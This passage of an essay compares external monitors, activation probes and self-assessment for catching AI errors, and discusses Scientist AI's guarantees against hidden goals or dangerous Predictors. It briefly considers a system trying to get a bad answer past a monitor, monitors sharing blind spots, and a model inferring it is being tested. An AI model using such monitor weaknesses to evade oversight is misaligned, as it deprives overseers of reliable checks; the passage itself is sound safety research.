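A monitor with access to the system's activations can judge an answer before it is finished. *LLM Microscope* (2025) reports that activations at the first token of a response predicted with about 75% accuracy whether the response would be correct. That number is hard to interpret without knowing the model's accuracy, since a monitor that always predicts "right" would be 75% accurate if the model answered 75% of questions correctly.

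*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives a fuller comparison, for models that pass text through the same layers several times. A probe on the activity during the first 48 tokens of 412 responses, none of which had yet stated an answer, predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUC of 0.758. A probe on surface features of the text scored 0.515, and a simple classifier that used the words of the question and the same 48 tokens scored 0.641. However, a language model trained on the text predicted correctness about as well as the activity probe in comparisons between different questions. The estimates are imprecise because only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong.

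The table converts the AUCs into accuracy after withholding. The conversion assumes that the system is right 80% of the time, that the monitor lets through 80% of the right answers, and that the monitor's scores for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width.

| Monitor | AUC | Wrong answers let through | Accuracy after withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models' stated confidence | 0.610 | 67% | 83% |
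| External monitor, familiar models | 0.863 | 24% | 93% |
| External monitor, unseen models | 0.814 | 34% | 90% |
| Probe on activity, before the answer | 0.758 | 44% | 88% |

In the last row, the external monitor was given finished responses, while the probe was given only the start of each response, and the two were tested on different questions. The row therefore does not show that reading the answer works better than reading the model's activity. A fair test would apply both to the same responses at the same point. Judging by the results of Ashuach and colleagues, access to a model's own activity may add little on mathematics and slightly more on facts.

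Companies that sell access to their models usually hide the activations, so outsiders can only use a monitor that reads text. The companies themselves can use either a text monitor or a probe that reads activations. One advantage of a probe is that they can stop a doubtful response early, which saves the computation needed to finish it.

Training the system to judge itself is a third possibility, but it can interfere with the system's main work. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that training a model to predict its own success may change the ability it is predicting, and therefore also measures how much of that ability the model keeps. An external monitor avoids this problem because training it leaves the system unchanged.

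### Errors that the monitor misses

A system without self-monitoring will not detect its own mistakes, and an external monitor will miss some of them too. In the example with 20 errors, the better monitor lets six through. The errors it misses may be the most serious. Hayes and colleagues found that their monitor was weakest on the hardest benchmarks, where right answers contain as many hesitations and qualifications as wrong ones. People most need help checking answers to these harder questions.

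One reply is that self-monitoring also misses many errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarises literature reporting that language models have limited ability to correct themselves without outside feedback. One study it cites found that weaker models corrected their own errors more often than stronger models did, apparently because the stronger models' errors were deeper. Moran and Whiting found that, on three of six benchmarks, a simple classifier judged a model's ability better than the model did, using only the text the model wrote while assessing itself.

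External monitors compare less favourably when the system has to respond to uncertainty during a task. If the monitor checks only the final answer and flags a probable error, the system may have to start again. Developers could instead run the monitor after every step and let ordinary code decide whether to repeat the step, ask a person or stop. The system as a whole would then still monitor itself, but the component that does the work would not. This would support a narrow version of the claim that self-monitoring is dispensable, in which a capable component does not need to judge its own work as long as something else does.

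### Monitors with the same blind spots

An external monitor is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the system. Ashuach and colleagues found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. If two models each answer 70% of questions correctly and are both right or both wrong on 80%, then both are wrong on 20%. So when the first model is wrong, the second is also wrong two times out of three. If their errors were unrelated, this would happen only three times out of ten.

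However, a monitor can recognise a wrong answer without being able to produce the right one. Hayes and colleagues found that a 0.8-billion-parameter version of their monitor had nearly the same AUC as a version ten times larger, although such a small model would answer far fewer of the questions itself. The monitor learns from marked examples which kinds of response tend to be wrong, and these examples can reveal mistakes that the system and the untrained monitor share. This works only where someone can mark the answers reliably. If people and language models share a misconception, the marks will reflect it.

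Another partial solution, suggested by Kumar and Garrabrant's argument for independent audits, is to make the monitor as different from the system as possible, for example by using different training data or methods. This conflicts with part of the Scientist AI proposal, in which one copy of the system may check another. A second copy could catch an answer that would be harmful to release, because it answers a different question from the first. But if the first copy underestimates a danger because of a gap in its data, the second has the same gap. Bengio and colleagues accept in their 2026 paper that their guarantee does not cover honest mistakes caused by missing data or too little computing power.

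The 2025 proposal also requires the monitor to be at least as capable as the system it monitors, so that the system cannot easily outwit it. Results with the small external monitors suggest that this is unnecessary for ordinary errors. It may still be necessary when a system is trying to get a bad answer past the monitor, a case that benchmark tests do not measure.

### Self-monitoring that returns during training

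Training may recreate self-monitoring in a system built without it, because self-monitoring is useful. Readers raised this objection to Byrnes's essay, pointing out that a system predicts the world better if it knows that it affects the world. A system also learns better if it has some knowledge of what it does not yet know. It may be hard to train a system to find these gaps without it also learning that more computing power would help to fill them.

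The reasoning models in Moran and Whiting's experiment show a mild form of this. They were rewarded in training for solving problems, and came to judge whether they could solve a problem by trying it. A model can get informative confidence this way without any stored knowledge of its abilities, so removing that knowledge would not stop it from judging itself.

Experiments on removing dangerous knowledge suggest how durable the removal of self-monitoring might be. Developers can try to make a model unlearn a subject after training, or filter the subject out of its training data, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did with documents related to biological threats. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, report that further training can quickly undo unlearning, while filtering is more resistant. They also trained a one-billion-parameter model to predict medical text badly while it learned from the filtered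 data. That model then needed more than 20 times as much further training on medical text to match an unfiltered model's performance on such text as a model trained only on filtered data.

Self-monitoring is harder to filter out than medical knowledge, most of which comes from documents that a filter can recognise. Developers could remove text about language models and how companies test them, which might weaken a system's self-model. But a system can also infer facts about its situation from the question it is given, as Claude 3 Opus did. Confidence is harder still to filter out, because it does not come from documents about confidence.

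In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues respond to the related worry that a hidden agent with its own goals could form inside Scientist AI. The system gives shorter theories a higher initial probability. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves that probability, so ten bits of hidden instructions make the theory initially 1,024 times less probable. The instructions would also use up computation that the system needs for its predictions.

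This is a better argument against hidden goals than against a self-model. Ten extra bits in a theory are offset if it predicts 1,000 observations better by 0.01 bits each. A hidden goal would not normally improve predictions, but true information about the system could, especially if the data include news about the system.

The 2026 version avoids much of this problem, because it does not require the Predictor to be ignorant of itself. It needs training not to favour Predictors that cause harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

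probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

They group possible Predictors by how well each meets the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. If R were one in a million and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a thousand.

They argue that both numbers are small but have not measured them in a working system. They also acknowledge that a Predictor could hold beliefs it can't express in words, which people would not find by questioning it. The guarantee covers only the Predictor, so someone could still build an agent around it that keeps a memory, pursues goals and develops a self-model.
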